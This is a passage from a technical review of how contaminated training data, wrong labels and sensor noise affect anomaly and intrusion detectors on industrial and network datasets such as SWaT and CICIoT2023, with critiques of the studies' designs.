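Ozbek and colleagues trained each detector on clean data and then on versions with contamination equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training rows. They repeated everything with three random seeds. They kept the threshold and test data the same, so any change in F1 came from the training data.

They contaminated the data in three ways. Random injection adds randomly chosen attack rows and treats them as normal, which could happen if an engineer merged two archives and lost the attack labels. Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack rows closest to the average normal row. Feature noise slightly alters the values in some of the normal rows, without adding any rows. The training pool held about 276,700 normal rows, so injecting 1% added about 2,770 attack rows, or 46 minutes of attack at one row a second.

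The histogram-based outlier score (HBOS) checks each channel separately and gives high scores to values that were rare in training. The cluster-based local outlier factor (CBLOF) groups the training data into clusters and scores a reading using its distance from them. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) measures a reading's distance from a centre estimated from the most concentrated part of the data. Angle-based outlier detection (ABOD) looks for points from which all the others lie in roughly the same direction, as they do when a point is far outside the data. The LSTM autoencoder reconstructs sequences of 30 rows with a recurrent neural network, which processes readings in order.

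The table shows averages over the three seeds. The largest loss is the biggest drop in F1 under any method and amount of contamination, and the last column is the clean F1 minus that loss.

| Detector | Clean F1 | Clean false-negative rate | Largest loss of F1 | F1 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 | 0.216 |
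| ABOD | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 | 0.200 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 | 0.565 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 | 0.200 |
| One-class SVM | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 | 0.746 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 | 0.768 |
| HBOS | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 | 0.764 |
| CBLOF | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 | 0.572 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 | 0.733 |
| MCD | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 | 0.600 |

The five detectors with the best clean scores had the five largest losses. Most of the loss occurred at the smallest injection. At 1% random injection, F1 fell to about 0.40 for LOF, 0.34 for nearest neighbours, 0.31 for ABOD and 0.44 for the LSTM autoencoder. The plain autoencoder declined more gradually and was lowest at 10%.

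Attacks make up 12.14% of the test rows, so a detector that raised an alarm on every row would have an F1 of 0.217. In their worst conditions, LOF, ABOD and nearest neighbours scored no higher.

The isolation forest's F1 did not drop with polluted training data, but even with clean training data it missed 42% of the attack rows, and its F1 was lower than PCA's worst. MCD's F1 dropped more than PCA's, which is a little surprising because MCD is designed to ignore outliers in its training data. MCD also had the lowest F1 of all with clean training data.

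Similarity-targeted injection did less harm than random injection at low levels, but severely damaged LOF, nearest neighbours and ABOD at 10%. The harm was probably delayed because only about 38,200 attack rows were available. The 1% level used the 7% of them that most resembled normal operation, while the 10% level used 72%, much as random injection did.

Feature noise had little effect on any detector, but the noise was very weak. Ozbek and colleagues tested only one strength, with a standard deviation 0.15 times that of each channel. Noise of that size raises a channel's variance by about 2% in the altered rows, and by about 0.2% across the whole training set when one row in ten is altered. By comparison, Windmann and colleagues simulated faults that include spikes of up to 7.5 standard deviations. The SWaT result therefore provides almost no evidence about training on data from a badly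 drifting or broken sensor, and Ozbek and colleagues themselves limit their conclusion to the strength they tested.

### Weak points in the SWaT experiment

Ozbek and colleagues split the rows at random for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, so many injected rows were probably near-copies of test rows. This is an inference from the design, since they did not measure it, but they acknowledge that neighbouring seconds can end up in different sets.

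At the 1% level, the nearest-neighbour detector's training sample of 50,000 rows would include about 500 attack rows. SWaT has 54,621 attack rows in total, so the sample would contain roughly one row for every 110 seconds of attack. According to Koh and colleagues, the average attack in SWaT lasts 1,561 seconds, which would leave about fourteen rows in the sample, well over the five that can hide an attack from this detector. These rows could be close copies of the rest of the attack, because a water tank doesn't change much in a minute or two.

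The experiment therefore mostly measures how well a detector recognises an attack after training on moments from that same attack. This is realistic for a pump that has been leaking since before the plant recorded its baseline. It is much less realistic when the training data contains an old intrusion and the detector later faces a different one. In that case, the losses for LOF and nearest neighbours would probably be smaller.

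The size of the dataset raises a related doubt. Ozbek and colleagues describe pooling SWaT's normal and attack recordings, but their pool has 449,919 rows, of which 12.14% are attacks, exactly the figures Koh and colleagues give for the attack recording alone. If the pool contains only that recording, the "normal" training rows come from the gaps between attacks, often within minutes of the test rows. That would inflate the clean scores of detectors that depend on close neighbours. Koh and colleagues, who trained on the separate normal recording, got an F1 of 0.774 for LOF, compared with 0.876 in Ozbek and colleagues' study. The isolation forest, which makes coarser distinctions, scored almost the same in both studies (0.736 and 0.733). The settings differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

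The LSTM autoencoder has a different problem. Its normal training data was a continuous recording, but the injected attack rows came from the randomly split pool. Ozbek and colleagues added these rows to the end of the recording, then cut the combined data into windows of 30 rows. They don't mention putting the rows back in time order. If they did not, a contaminated window under random injection mixes up to 30 unrelated moments from different attacks, a sequence no real plant could produce. A network that learns to reconstruct such sequences may learn to reconstruct almost anything, including real attacks. The randomly split pool also appears to cover the period on which they tested this detector.

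This is also an inference, but two of the results fit it. Nearly all of the LSTM autoencoder's performance loss had already occurred at 1%, and adding more attack rows made it no worse. Up to 5%, similarity-targeted injection harmed it much less, perhaps because rows near the average resemble one another and make less chaotic windows. An unnoticed attack in a real archive would be one continuous episode, and the experiment doesn't show how that would affect the model.

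The tuning favoured the neural detectors. Ozbek and colleagues tried 426 configurations of the autoencoder and 216 of the LSTM autoencoder, and picked the final versions partly for F1 under 10% similarity-targeted injection. Of the other nine detectors, they tuned only PCA and the one-class SVM, and selected neither for robustness. Since the neural detectors still lost far more than PCA, correcting this bias would probably widen the gap.

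The losses in the table do not include damage to the threshold, because Ozbek and colleagues reset it using labelled attacks, which few plants have. Koh and colleagues show that a lack of labels can make detection much worse even when the training data is clean. Their detector had an F1 of 0.850 on SWaT with the best possible threshold, but only 0.217 when they set the threshold without labels, at the mean or median anomaly score. Flagging everything would give the same 0.217. A rule based on clustering the scores gave 0.840.

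None of this undermines the finding that PCA, HBOS, the one-class SVM and the isolation forest were stable on SWaT, since the near-copies should have made the test harder for them too. But the result comes from one plant, with mostly narrow attacks.

### Contaminated network traffic

The older evidence comes mainly from network traffic. In *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024) tested six neural detectors with attack traffic making up as much as 12% of the final training set, and averaged F1 over 20 runs. The table shows their results on three established datasets, with clean training data and with 12% contamination.

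| Detector | How it scores traffic | KDDCUP | NSL-KDD | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | reconstruction error | 0.94 → 0.70 | 0.94 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.23 |
| DUAD | reconstruction error, after dropping scattered clusters from the training data | 0.97 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.79 | 0.57 → 0.43 |
| DAGMM | estimated density of compressed data | 0.94 → 0.41 | 0.86 → 0.78 | 0.42 → 0.16 |
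| DSEBM | a learned "energy", high for unusual inputs | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.79 | 0.33 → 0.32 |
| ALAD | reconstruction error in a generative adversarial network | 0.95 → 0.83 | 0.89 → 0.84 | 0.50 → 0.35 |
| NeuTraL AD | comparison with learned transformations of the input | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.62 → 0.25 |

No detector was reliably robust. DSEBM's F1 fell by 0.04 on KDDCUP but by about 0.15 on NSL-KDD, a revised version of the same data without the duplicate records. DAGMM lost more than half its F1 on KDDCUP but much less on NSL-KDD. A detector's result on one contaminated dataset is therefore poor evidence of how contamination will affect it on another, and this also applies to the results in the SWaT table.

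Most of the detectors lost the largest share of their F1 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the most recent of the three datasets. Nkashama and colleagues attribute this to attacks in that dataset that closely resemble ordinary traffic, which makes them hard to separate even before contamination. DSEBM's F1 barely changed, but it was only 0.33 with clean training data.

Two of the datasets Nkashama and colleagues used contain IoT traffic. On CICIoT2023, NeuTraL AD had the best clean F1, at 0.852, but its score fell by more than 30% at 12% contamination. On Kitsune, which holds traffic from a commercial video surveillance system, no detector scored above 0.70. An autoencoder they modified to resist contamination did better than the standard one on both datasets. They also warn that KDDCUP and NSL-KDD no longer reflect real networks. KDDCUP is more than 20 years old, so the high clean scores on it are weak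 evidence of how well detectors would catch current attacks.

All these figures come from experiments that mixed many kinds of attack in both the contamination and the test data. Accidental contamination probably isn't usually that varied. If a camera is already infected while someone records its "normal" traffic, the recording contains one kind of attack. An earlier version of the study, *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), tested this case with an autoencoder on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, contaminating 1% of the training data with a single kind of attack.

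Contaminating the training data with distributed denial-of-service traffic lowered overall F1 from 0.63 to 0.57. Botnet traffic lowered it to 0.53, and ordinary denial-of-service traffic to 0.50. The overall score can be misleading, because the autoencoder detected no botnet attacks after the botnet contamination, even though F1 fell by only 0.10.

A 5% mixture of all attack types in the training data had a less predictable effect. The autoencoder caught more of some attacks, including infiltration and SQL injection (the insertion of malicious database commands), but it also raised more false alarms on harmless traffic. Its detection rates for those attacks remained low, so the extra false alarms outweighed the gain.

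As in the SWaT study, the training and test traffic in these experiments came from the same recordings, so the test data probably contains near-copies of the attacks hidden in the training data. This is a weaker objection for network data, because the same malware tends to generate the same kind of traffic on every device it infects. A deployed detector could well encounter close copies of the attacks hidden in its training data.

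### Why some tests find little harm

Several 2026 papers that introduce new detectors also test the effect of contamination, and some of their results look far milder. In *COMET*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) placed artificial anomalies in 5%, 10% or 25% of the training readings of five datasets and retrained eight detectors. They report VUS-PR, a metric related to AUPRC that gives partial credit for alarms near the edges of an anomaly.

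On SWaT, an LSTM autoencoder scored 0.468 with clean training data and 0.470 at 25% contamination. COMET without its test-time adaptation rose from 0.655 to 0.718. VTT, a transformer-based model, was the only one of the eight detectors whose score clearly dropped on SWaT, from 0.437 to 0.339 at 5% contamination. Park and colleagues used one random seed, so a change of a few hundredths in either direction may be due to chance.

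The contamination was heavier than these results suggest. If the anomalies fell at random, even at the 5% level about nine in ten of the 100-reading training windows contained at least one. But each anomaly affected only a fifth of the channels, lasted for either one reading or twenty, and usually shifted the values to about three standard deviations from the mean. These brief, varied disturbances have little in common with the attacks in SWaT, so a model that learned to accept them would not necessarily accept an attack. When Ozbek and colleagues trained their LSTM autoencoder on rows from the actual attacks, its F1 halved.

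Contamination could hardly have lowered some of the other scores, because they were already close to random with clean training data. On WADI, the seven older detectors scored between 0.058 and 0.067 with clean training data. Anomalies make up 5.7% of the test readings, so ranking the readings at random would do about as well. The same is true on SMAP, a set of satellite telemetry, where these detectors scored between 0.11 and 0.14 and the share of anomalies is 12.8%.

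Koh and colleagues instead added real anomalies to the training data of their detector, AdaTrendLike. They moved between 10% and 50% of the "abnormal samples" over from the test data, which clearly harmed performance on two datasets and did little harm on three. The percentages appear to be shares of the test anomalies, not of the training set. The table shows them as shares of the training set, calculated from the dataset sizes, along with the F1 that a detector would get by flagging everything.

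| Dataset | Anomalies as share of final training set | Clean F1 | F1 from flagging everything | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 1.1–5.2% | 0.850 | 0.217 | clear |
| PSM (servers) | 1.8–8.4% | 0.687 | 0.435 | clear |
| SMAP (satellite) | 3.9–16.8% | 0.377 | 0.227 | little |
| MSL (Mars rover) | 1.3–6.2% | 0.310 | 0.190 | little |
| SMD (servers) | 0.4–2.0% | 0.203 | 0.080 | little |

Koh and colleagues attribute the differences to the kind of anomaly in each dataset. AdaTrendLike learns smooth, long-term trends, so it can learn to treat SWaT's gradual anomalies as normal, but not the abrupt spikes in SMAP and MSL. They argue that the anomalies in SMD are too few and too subtle to change what the model learns. On PSM, the model trained on contaminated data widened its estimate of normal variation until it covered many of the anomalies.

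The table suggests a simpler explanation, that contamination did clear harm where the clean detector had more performance to lose. On the two datasets with clear harm, SWaT and PSM, the clean detector beat the score for flagging everything by 0.63 and 0.25. On the other three, the margin was 0.15 or less. Both explanations may be partly right, and five datasets can't separate them. SMAP received the heaviest contamination, but its small loss is evidence of robustness only if the detector worked well there to begin with.

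Koh and colleagues scored each contaminated model on the full test set and again without the anomalies they had added to the training data. The second test is a useful precaution because it excludes exact copies of training readings, but if they picked readings individually, the neighbouring seconds of the same anomaly stayed in the test set.

Gao and colleagues' contamination test of their detector, CAPS, shows how much the choice of measure matters. CAPS takes windows assumed to be normal, generates an anomalous counterpart for each and learns to tell the two apart. Gao and colleagues gave it 100 such windows for each of 17 series of web-service measurements from the IOPS collection, and replaced up to 30 with real anomalies from other series. The results are averages over five runs, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

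| Contaminated windows | VUS-PR | F1 | Affiliation-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.341 | 0.375 | 0.857 |
| 1% | 0.312 | 0.350 | 0.843 |
| 5% | 0.294 | 0.327 | 0.845 |
| 10% | 0.295 | 0.317 | 0.845 |
| 30% | 0.267 | 0.333 | 0.826 |

CAPS lost 22% of its VUS-PR score at the highest contamination level, but less than 4% of its affiliation-F score, which measures how close alarms are to real anomalous events. If a paper reported only one of these metrics, the choice would determine whether it could fairly call CAPS robust. More than a third of the VUS-PR loss had already occurred when 1% of the training windows were contaminated, which matches the steep early losses on SWaT. The contaminating anomalies did some harm even though they came from different series and so can't have been near-copies of the test data.

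The mild results therefore don't contradict the severe ones. The severe losses occur when the hidden anomalies closely resemble those in the test data and the detector would have worked well if trained on clean data. If either condition doesn't hold, the measured harm is smaller, whether or not the detector is robust.

### Poisoning detectors that keep retraining

The experiments so far simulate accidental contamination or, at most, an attacker who adds ordinary attack data to the training set. A more capable attacker would choose false data to hide one particular attack later. The obvious targets are detectors that plants regularly retrain on recent data because pumps wear and processes change. Each retraining gives an attacker another chance to influence what the detector treats as normal.

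In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied this threat against autoencoders that monitor physical processes. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the model and its retraining schedule. The attacker could falsify sensor readings but could not enter the plant's control network, so the controller received the same false values as the detector. The plant retrained the model only on data that had not raised an alarm, which limited how much the attacker could change the readings at each step.

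The autoencoder resisted poisoning better than research on image and malware classifiers had suggested. Poisoning did not hide any of the ten SWaT attacks relevant to the test. In other experiments, on synthetic and real process data, poisoning succeeded only for a small set of attack types and sizes. Kravchik and Shabtai conclude that neural detectors that monitor physical processes may be harder to poison than those in other fields.

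That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only ten attacks on one testbed and one family of detector. Other methods might still work even though the ones tried failed.

Much of the resistance may come from Kravchik and Shabtai's assumption that data raising an alarm is kept out of the training set. When Ozbek and colleagues let attack rows into an autoencoder's training data without screening, its F1 fell by 0.302. Screening by alarm would have removed most of those rows, but not the ones the detector already misses. With clean training data, the autoencoder on SWaT missed 20% of attack rows and the isolation forest missed 42%, and all of those rows would enter the next round of training as normal data.

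The rule also does not protect against tampering with records after the detector has checked them. Ozbek and colleagues list a compromised historian, the archive of sensor readings, as one way that training data can go wrong. An intruder who could edit that archive would not need to get false readings past the detector.

A detector that is stable under accidental contamination may not resist a deliberate attack. PCA was among the most stable detectors on SWaT, but Ozbek and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Rubinstein and others in which poisoning distorted PCA-based detectors in particular. Ozbek and colleagues describe their own contamination as weaker than the worst an attacker could do, and they did not test any detector against false data designed to defeat it.

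## What do wrong labels do to a classifier trained on labelled attacks?

With plenty of data, random labelling errors mostly leave a supervised classifier's decision boundary in place, but errors in one direction, such as attacks labelled as normal, move it.

### Where wrong labels come from

Labelling network traffic takes expertise and a lot of time, so people use shortcuts. Abrishami (2022), in *An Effective Approach to Detect Label Noise*, describes several that produce wrong labels. Many datasets get their labels from intrusion detection software with fixed rules. If nobody updates the rules, a new kind of attack may match none of them and be labelled normal. Another shortcut is to set up a honeypot, a decoy machine that attracts attackers, and label everything that reaches it as malicious, although some of that traffic is harmless. Human analysts also make mistakes, disagree with one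 another or have too little information to decide.

Labels for industrial data often depend on someone's record of when things happened. Suppose an engineer logs both the start and the end of an attack two minutes late. The first two minutes of the attack then count as normal, and the two minutes after it ends count as an attack. The average attack in SWaT lasts about 26 minutes, so this would mislabel about 8% of the attack's rows. The errors all fall at the edges of the attack, where a classifier needs correct labels to raise an alarm early.

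Labels taken from repair logs can be wrong for much longer. A log shows when a technician replaced a pump, not when the pump began to fail, so weeks of failing operation may be labelled "healthy". If the technician replaced a part that was working, healthy data gets a fault label.

Someone who tampers with labels can also choose which ones to change. Abrishami expects that relabelling examples from one attack category will mostly make the classifier miss more attacks in that category. If the category is rare, overall accuracy will barely change.

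Abrishami sorts label errors into three types. Some are completely random, some are more common in certain classes, and some depend on the record itself, for example when it resembles another class. Outdated rules, honeypots and mistimed logs produce errors of the last two types. Most experiments use completely random errors, which are easier to simulate.

### High accuracy can hide missed attacks

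*Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026) compared four supervised classifiers on CICIoT2023, Edge-IIoTset and N-BaIoT. The classifiers were a random forest, a gradient boosting machine (which adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones), logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a neural network.

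Even in their results on clean CICIoT2023 data, F1 was well below accuracy. The random forest had an accuracy of 99.29% and an F1 of 74.24%. Gradient boosting had 99.06% and 71.06%, and logistic regression had 83.88% and 53.89%.

Wulnye and colleagues do not say how they averaged F1 over the classes. The wide gap between F1 and accuracy suggests that they counted every class equally, because an average weighted by class size would be close to the accuracy. A classifier that handled 25 of CICIoT2023's 34 classes (33 attacks and normal traffic) almost perfectly and missed the other nine entirely would have an average F1 of about 74%. If those nine classes made up less than 1% of the records, its accuracy could still exceed 99%. The real failures are probably spread more evenly, but the forest must have done badly on several rare attacks even on uncorrupted data.

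Wulnye and colleagues' copy of CICIoT2023 has 1,048,575 records, exactly the number of rows that fit below the header in an Excel sheet. A spreadsheet program may have cut off the rest of the file, which could have left some attacks with very few examples.

### What happens when labels are flipped?

Wulnye and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on corrupted data. Flipping labels did the most harm, lowering accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and the neural network lost the most, while the performance of the two tree-based methods fell less.

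The other three kinds of corruption changed or added records rather than changing labels. Injecting extreme values and disguising attack records as normal traffic did harm mostly on CICIoT2023, again mainly to logistic regression and the neural network. Adding artificial outliers had milder effects.

The 40% figure is hard to interpret because Wulnye and colleagues don't state how many labels they flipped or whether the test labels stayed correct. If 40% of the test labels were flipped too, even a perfect classifier would lose 40 points of accuracy, because its correct answers on those examples would count as errors. The comparison between the four classifiers is more informative than the size of the drop, since all four presumably faced the same corruption.

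An earlier study shows how much the test labels matter. In *Robustness Evaluations of Sustainable Machine Learning Models against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Dunn, Moustafa and Turnbull flipped 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in two traffic datasets, ToN_IoT and UNSW-NB15. They trained a random forest, a gradient boosting model, a neural network and naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier) to separate normal traffic from attacks.

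If a share r of the test labels is flipped at random, a classifier with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of r + (1 − 2r)a, even if training on bad labels did it no harm. The table compares this value with the accuracy of the best classifier at each flip rate.

| Labels flipped | ToN_IoT, reported | ToN_IoT, predicted for an unharmed classifier | UNSW-NB15, reported | UNSW-NB15, predicted for an unharmed classifier |
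|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.99% | 99.99% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| 20% | 79.9% | 80.0% | 78.8% | 79.3% |
| 30% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 68.9% | 69.6% |

The match is so close that Dunn and colleagues very probably scored the classifiers against flipped labels. The detection rates also suggest this. If about 35% of the ToN_IoT records are attacks, an unharmed classifier scored this way would appear to detect 91%, 68% and 56% of them at flip rates of 5%, 20% and 30%, almost the same as the reported rates. Dunn and colleagues describe flipping only training labels, but they also mention tenfold cross-validation, which would explain the pattern because it scores a classifier on held-out parts of its own training data.

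Dunn and colleagues' results suggest that the three stronger classifiers are robust to poisoning, at least when the label errors are random, although the paper concludes that they are not robust to any level of it. Naive Bayes is an exception. With 30% of labels flipped on ToN_IoT, its accuracy fell to 51.2% and it raised alarms on 80.1% of the normal traffic, far worse than flipped test labels alone would produce.

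In *Exploring Impact of Data Noise on IoT Security*, Matinkhah, Morshedi and Mostafavi (2023) tested a decision tree on four traffic datasets with noise added to the training data, the test data or both. Accuracy was lowest when both were noisy, but the extra loss does not show that the tree learned less well, because noise in the test data makes records harder to classify and wrong test labels turn correct answers into errors. The experiment was also small. They report training on 573 records, tuning on another 573 and testing on 1,720, whereas one of the datasets, BoT-IoT, has more than 73 million.

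Measured accuracy falls much less when the test labels are clean. In *Enhancing Robustness of On-line Learning Models on Highly Noisy Data*, Zhao, Birke and colleagues (2021) used N-BaIoT traffic from a smart thermostat, with ten kinds of attack plus normal traffic. They kept the first 6,000 training records clean and gave 40% of the remaining 27,000 a random wrong label, so about a third of all training labels were wrong. A small neural network's accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 89.6%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each record based on the five most similar training records, fell from 98.3% to 92.3%.

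The evidence on neural networks is therefore mixed. Wulnye and colleagues' network was among the classifiers most affected by wrong labels, while the one Zhao, Birke and colleagues used was less affected than nearest neighbours, though less accurate to begin with. Network size and training time probably matter more than whether the classifier is a neural network.

### Filtering labels as they arrive

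Zhao, Birke and colleagues (2019) proposed RAD (Robust Anomaly Detector), a way to clean labels while a classifier is in use, and extended it in their 2021 paper. RAD uses two models. One checks the labels, and the other learns to recognise attacks. In the thermostat experiment, the label-quality model was the small neural network and the classifier used nearest neighbours.

1. Both models train on a starting set of records with trusted labels, here 6,000.
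2. A new batch of 300 labelled records arrives. The label-quality model predicts a class for each one. RAD keeps the record if the prediction matches its label and discards it otherwise.
3. Both models retrain on everything kept so far, and the next batch arrives.
4. To classify new traffic, RAD uses both models. If they disagree, it follows the more confident one, after weighting each model's confidence by its recent accuracy on test data.

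The voting version of RAD rechecks discarded records. If the classifier's prediction matches the original label, RAD keeps the record. If the two models predict the same label but it differs from the original, RAD changes the label to their prediction. RAD stores the remaining records and rechecks some of them as the models improve.

In the active-learning version, a human expert decides the label of any record whose given label neither model agrees with. In the 2019 experiments, the expert had to check about 35% of the incoming records when 30% of the labels were wrong.

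The table gives the 2021 results for thermostat attacks, with clean test labels.

| Method | Accuracy with 30% wrong labels | Accuracy with 40% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, no cleaning | 95.47% | 92.27% |
| Both models combined, no cleaning | 98.06% | 97.51% |
| RAD | 99.01% | 98.95% |
| RAD with voting | 99.21% | 99.07% |
| RAD with an expert | 99.72% | 99.58% |

The paper's headline gain of 7 points at 40% noise compares RAD with the nearest-neighbour classifier alone. Much of that gain comes from combining two models, which helps even without cleaning. At 30% noise, cleaning adds a little under one point to the combined models, but that cuts their errors by about half. The 2019 version, which did not combine the models' predictions, gained 2 points at the same noise level, from 96.1% to 98.1%.

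An expert's checks improve accuracy more when the records are selected rather than drawn at random. When Zhao, Birke and colleagues limited the expert to a selected 20% of each batch at 30% noise, accuracy was 99.68%, almost as high as with unlimited checks. When the expert checked the same number of randomly chosen records, accuracy was 98.85%, slightly lower than for basic RAD, which uses no expert.

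RAD depends on its trusted starting set. With 2,000 clean records, the basic and voting versions came within 5 points of a system that could identify every wrong label, and with 6,000 they almost matched it. But the size of the starting set made little difference to the versions that use an expert. Step 4 also needs some correctly labelled test data, which a plant would have to collect separately.

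### Checking labels with a decision tree

Abrishami's method cleans an existing dataset instead of a stream. A decision tree sorts the records into groups, called leaves, according to their values. If each leaf must hold a minimum number of records, the tree cannot create a separate leaf for every wrong label. Mislabelled records then tend to end up in leaves with similar records that are correctly labelled.

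For example, if a leaf contains 190 records labelled as flooding and 10 labelled as scanning, the method treats the 10 scanning labels as suspect. A human reviewer checks only the cases the model is least certain about, rather than the whole dataset. In tests on IoT traffic with random label errors, the method found up to 98% of the wrong labels. That figure does not count the correct labels it flagged, which also take up a reviewer's time.

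Abrishami also shows why correcting labels by majority vote among the nearest records is risky. This method relabels a genuine attack record as normal when normal traffic surrounds it. An attacker who can add records could exploit this by surrounding a falsely labelled record with others given the same false label.

### Learning a new attack from ten examples

Even random labelling errors do serious harm when the classifier has few examples, as it does whenever it has to learn a new attack quickly. Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues (2026) developed a method called NAFN for this case in *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels*.

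NAFN starts with a neural network trained on normal traffic and common attacks, all with correct labels. The model turns each network connection into a list of numbers, so that similar connections get similar lists. In the main experiments, NAFN then receives ten labelled connections for each of three rare attacks, and some of these labels are wrong.

For each new attack, NAFN averages the ten examples into a prototype. It recalculates the prototype from the half most similar to it, and repeats this several times. It then scores each example by its similarity to its own prototype minus its similarity to the closest prototype of another class, and keeps the five with the highest scores. It then generates five artificial examples that resemble the ones it kept, guided partly by how much the familiar classes vary.

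On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with half the new labels wrong, a nearest-neighbour classifier had an F1 of 35% on the new attacks without cleaning and 87% with it. A method could cope with this many wrong labels because they were spread over the three new classes, so an attack's own examples were still the largest group under its label.

Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues also tried filtering the data with two general-purpose outlier detectors, the local outlier factor and an isolation forest. Both often gave worse results on the new attacks than no cleaning. When five out of ten examples are wrong, the wrong ones are too common to be outliers in any useful sense.

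The main weakness of the experiment is that Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues swapped labels only among the new attacks, so a scan might be labelled as a password attack but never as "normal". Labelling attacks as normal could be more harmful, because a classifier that learns to treat an attack as normal raises no alarm for it, whereas an operator might still respond to an attack with the wrong name.

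### When cleaning removes correct examples

Filters flag labels that seem out of place, and a correctly labelled rare attack can be flagged too. Suppose a dataset has 990 normal records and 10 correctly labelled examples of a rare attack, and 10 of the normal records are mislabelled as that attack. Deleting all 20 records labelled as the attack would raise the share of correct labels from 99% to 100%, but would leave no examples of the attack.

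Basic RAD would similarly discard every example of an attack that is missing from its starting set, because the label-quality model cannot predict a class it has never seen. Both models retrain only on the records that pass the filter, so neither would ever learn the new attack. The thermostat experiment could not reveal this problem, because its 11 classes were equally common and the same classes appeared throughout.

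NAFN has a different drawback. In these experiments it removed five of the ten examples whatever the true error rate, so if only one label was wrong, at least four of the discarded examples were correctly labelled. When no labels were wrong, cleaning usually lowered overall F1 by 1% to 5%, but it lowered F1 on the new attacks by up to about 20%. Cleaning is therefore worthwhile only when wrong labels are common enough that the benefit of removing them outweighs this loss, and a plant rarely knows its error rate in advance.

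Relabelling suspicious records instead of deleting them keeps more data but can introduce new errors. Zhao, Birke and colleagues saw this when using RAD to predict how computing tasks at Google would end. Both models sometimes predicted the same wrong class, and the voting version then replaced correct labels with wrong ones. It was still slightly more accurate than basic RAD because it kept more training data. However, overall accuracy barely reflects performance on two of the four outcomes, which together made up about 0.3% of the tasks.

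An expert can recover rare examples only if they are sent for checking. When RAD limits the number of checks, it gives priority to records on which the two models disagree or have low confidence. If both models classify a new attack as normal traffic with high confidence, its records will be near the bottom of the list. Reserving some of the expert's time for discarded records with rare or new labels, regardless of the models' confidence, would catch some of these cases.

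## What do noise, drift and failed sensors do to a detector in service?

A detector trained on good data can still fail in use, because sensors wear, drift and drop out after training. In the broadest benchmark of this problem, Zhevnenko and colleagues trained fourteen detectors on only the normal data from five public datasets and two private industrial ones, then disturbed only the test data. They set each threshold on undisturbed validation data and kept it fixed, because a plant cannot recalibrate at the moment a sensor fails. A drop in F1 can therefore come from a threshold that no longer suits the data, from anomaly scores that rank anomalies less reliably above normal data, or from both.

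### Noise changes which detector does best

Zhevnenko and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to every reading in every channel, in proportion to that channel's standard deviation. The table shows four of their results on SWaT. With graph attention, the model learns how much weight to give each related sensor.

| Detector | Type | Clean F1 | F1 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBAD | graph autoencoder | 0.804 | 0.677 |
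| STGAT-MAD | graph attention, reconstruction | 0.759 | 0.680 |
| MTAD-GAT | graph attention, forecasting and reconstruction | 0.762 | 0.756 |
| USAD | autoencoder with two decoders | 0.763 | 0.755 |

The detector that scores best on clean data can be among the worst on noisy data. GDN, a graph model that forecasts each sensor's readings, had the highest clean F1 of the fourteen detectors, at 0.815, but its score collapsed after modest noise was added. GANF, which combines a graph with normalizing flows, stayed close to its clean score of 0.80.

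Windmann and colleagues found similar reversals among forecasting models, which many detectors are built on. Some models with low error on clean data became much less accurate under simulated sensor faults. However, their test compared each forecast with the true future value, whereas a detector in service compares it with a reading that may be faulty. The detector can therefore raise a false alarm even when the forecast is right.

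The stable scores on SWaT may be less impressive than they look. According to *DAICS*, the attacks in SWaT last between two minutes and nine hours. The nine-hour attack covers 32,400 rows, or 59% of all attack rows. A detector that found only that attack, with no false alarms, would have an F1 of 0.74, and ten of the fourteen detectors scored between 0.75 and 0.775 on clean data. Zhevnenko and colleagues call their scores event-level, but they also describe the task as classifying windows. If each window counts separately, MTAD-GAT and USAD could have kept nearly all their F1 by continuing to flag the nine-hour attack.

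The Tennessee Eastman results have a similar weakness. THOC, which learns clusters of normal behaviour at several time scales, lost between 45% and 70% of its F1 under noise on SWaT and WADI, but its F1 stayed at about 0.90 on Tennessee Eastman. Anomalies fill 70% of each Tennessee Eastman simulation, so flagging everything would score 0.82. Disturbance strength also depended on a coefficient that varied between datasets, so comparing drops across datasets is risky.

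### Why short attacks disappear first

Many detectors raise an alarm only after several high scores in a row, which suppresses false alarms from momentary glitches. The detector in *DAICS* requires its prediction error to exceed the threshold for 30 consecutive seconds. Noise makes some readings during an attack look normal, and each one restarts the count.

The effect depends heavily on how long the attack lasts. The table gives the chance of at least one unbroken run of 30 high scores during the attack, assuming each second's score exceeds the threshold independently of the others.

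| Share of attack seconds above the threshold | 2-minute attack | 15-minute attack | 9-hour attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 38% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 2% | 20% | almost 100% |

An unbroken run has many chances to occur during a long attack but very few during a short one. The exact figures would differ for real scores, which are not independent from one second to the next.

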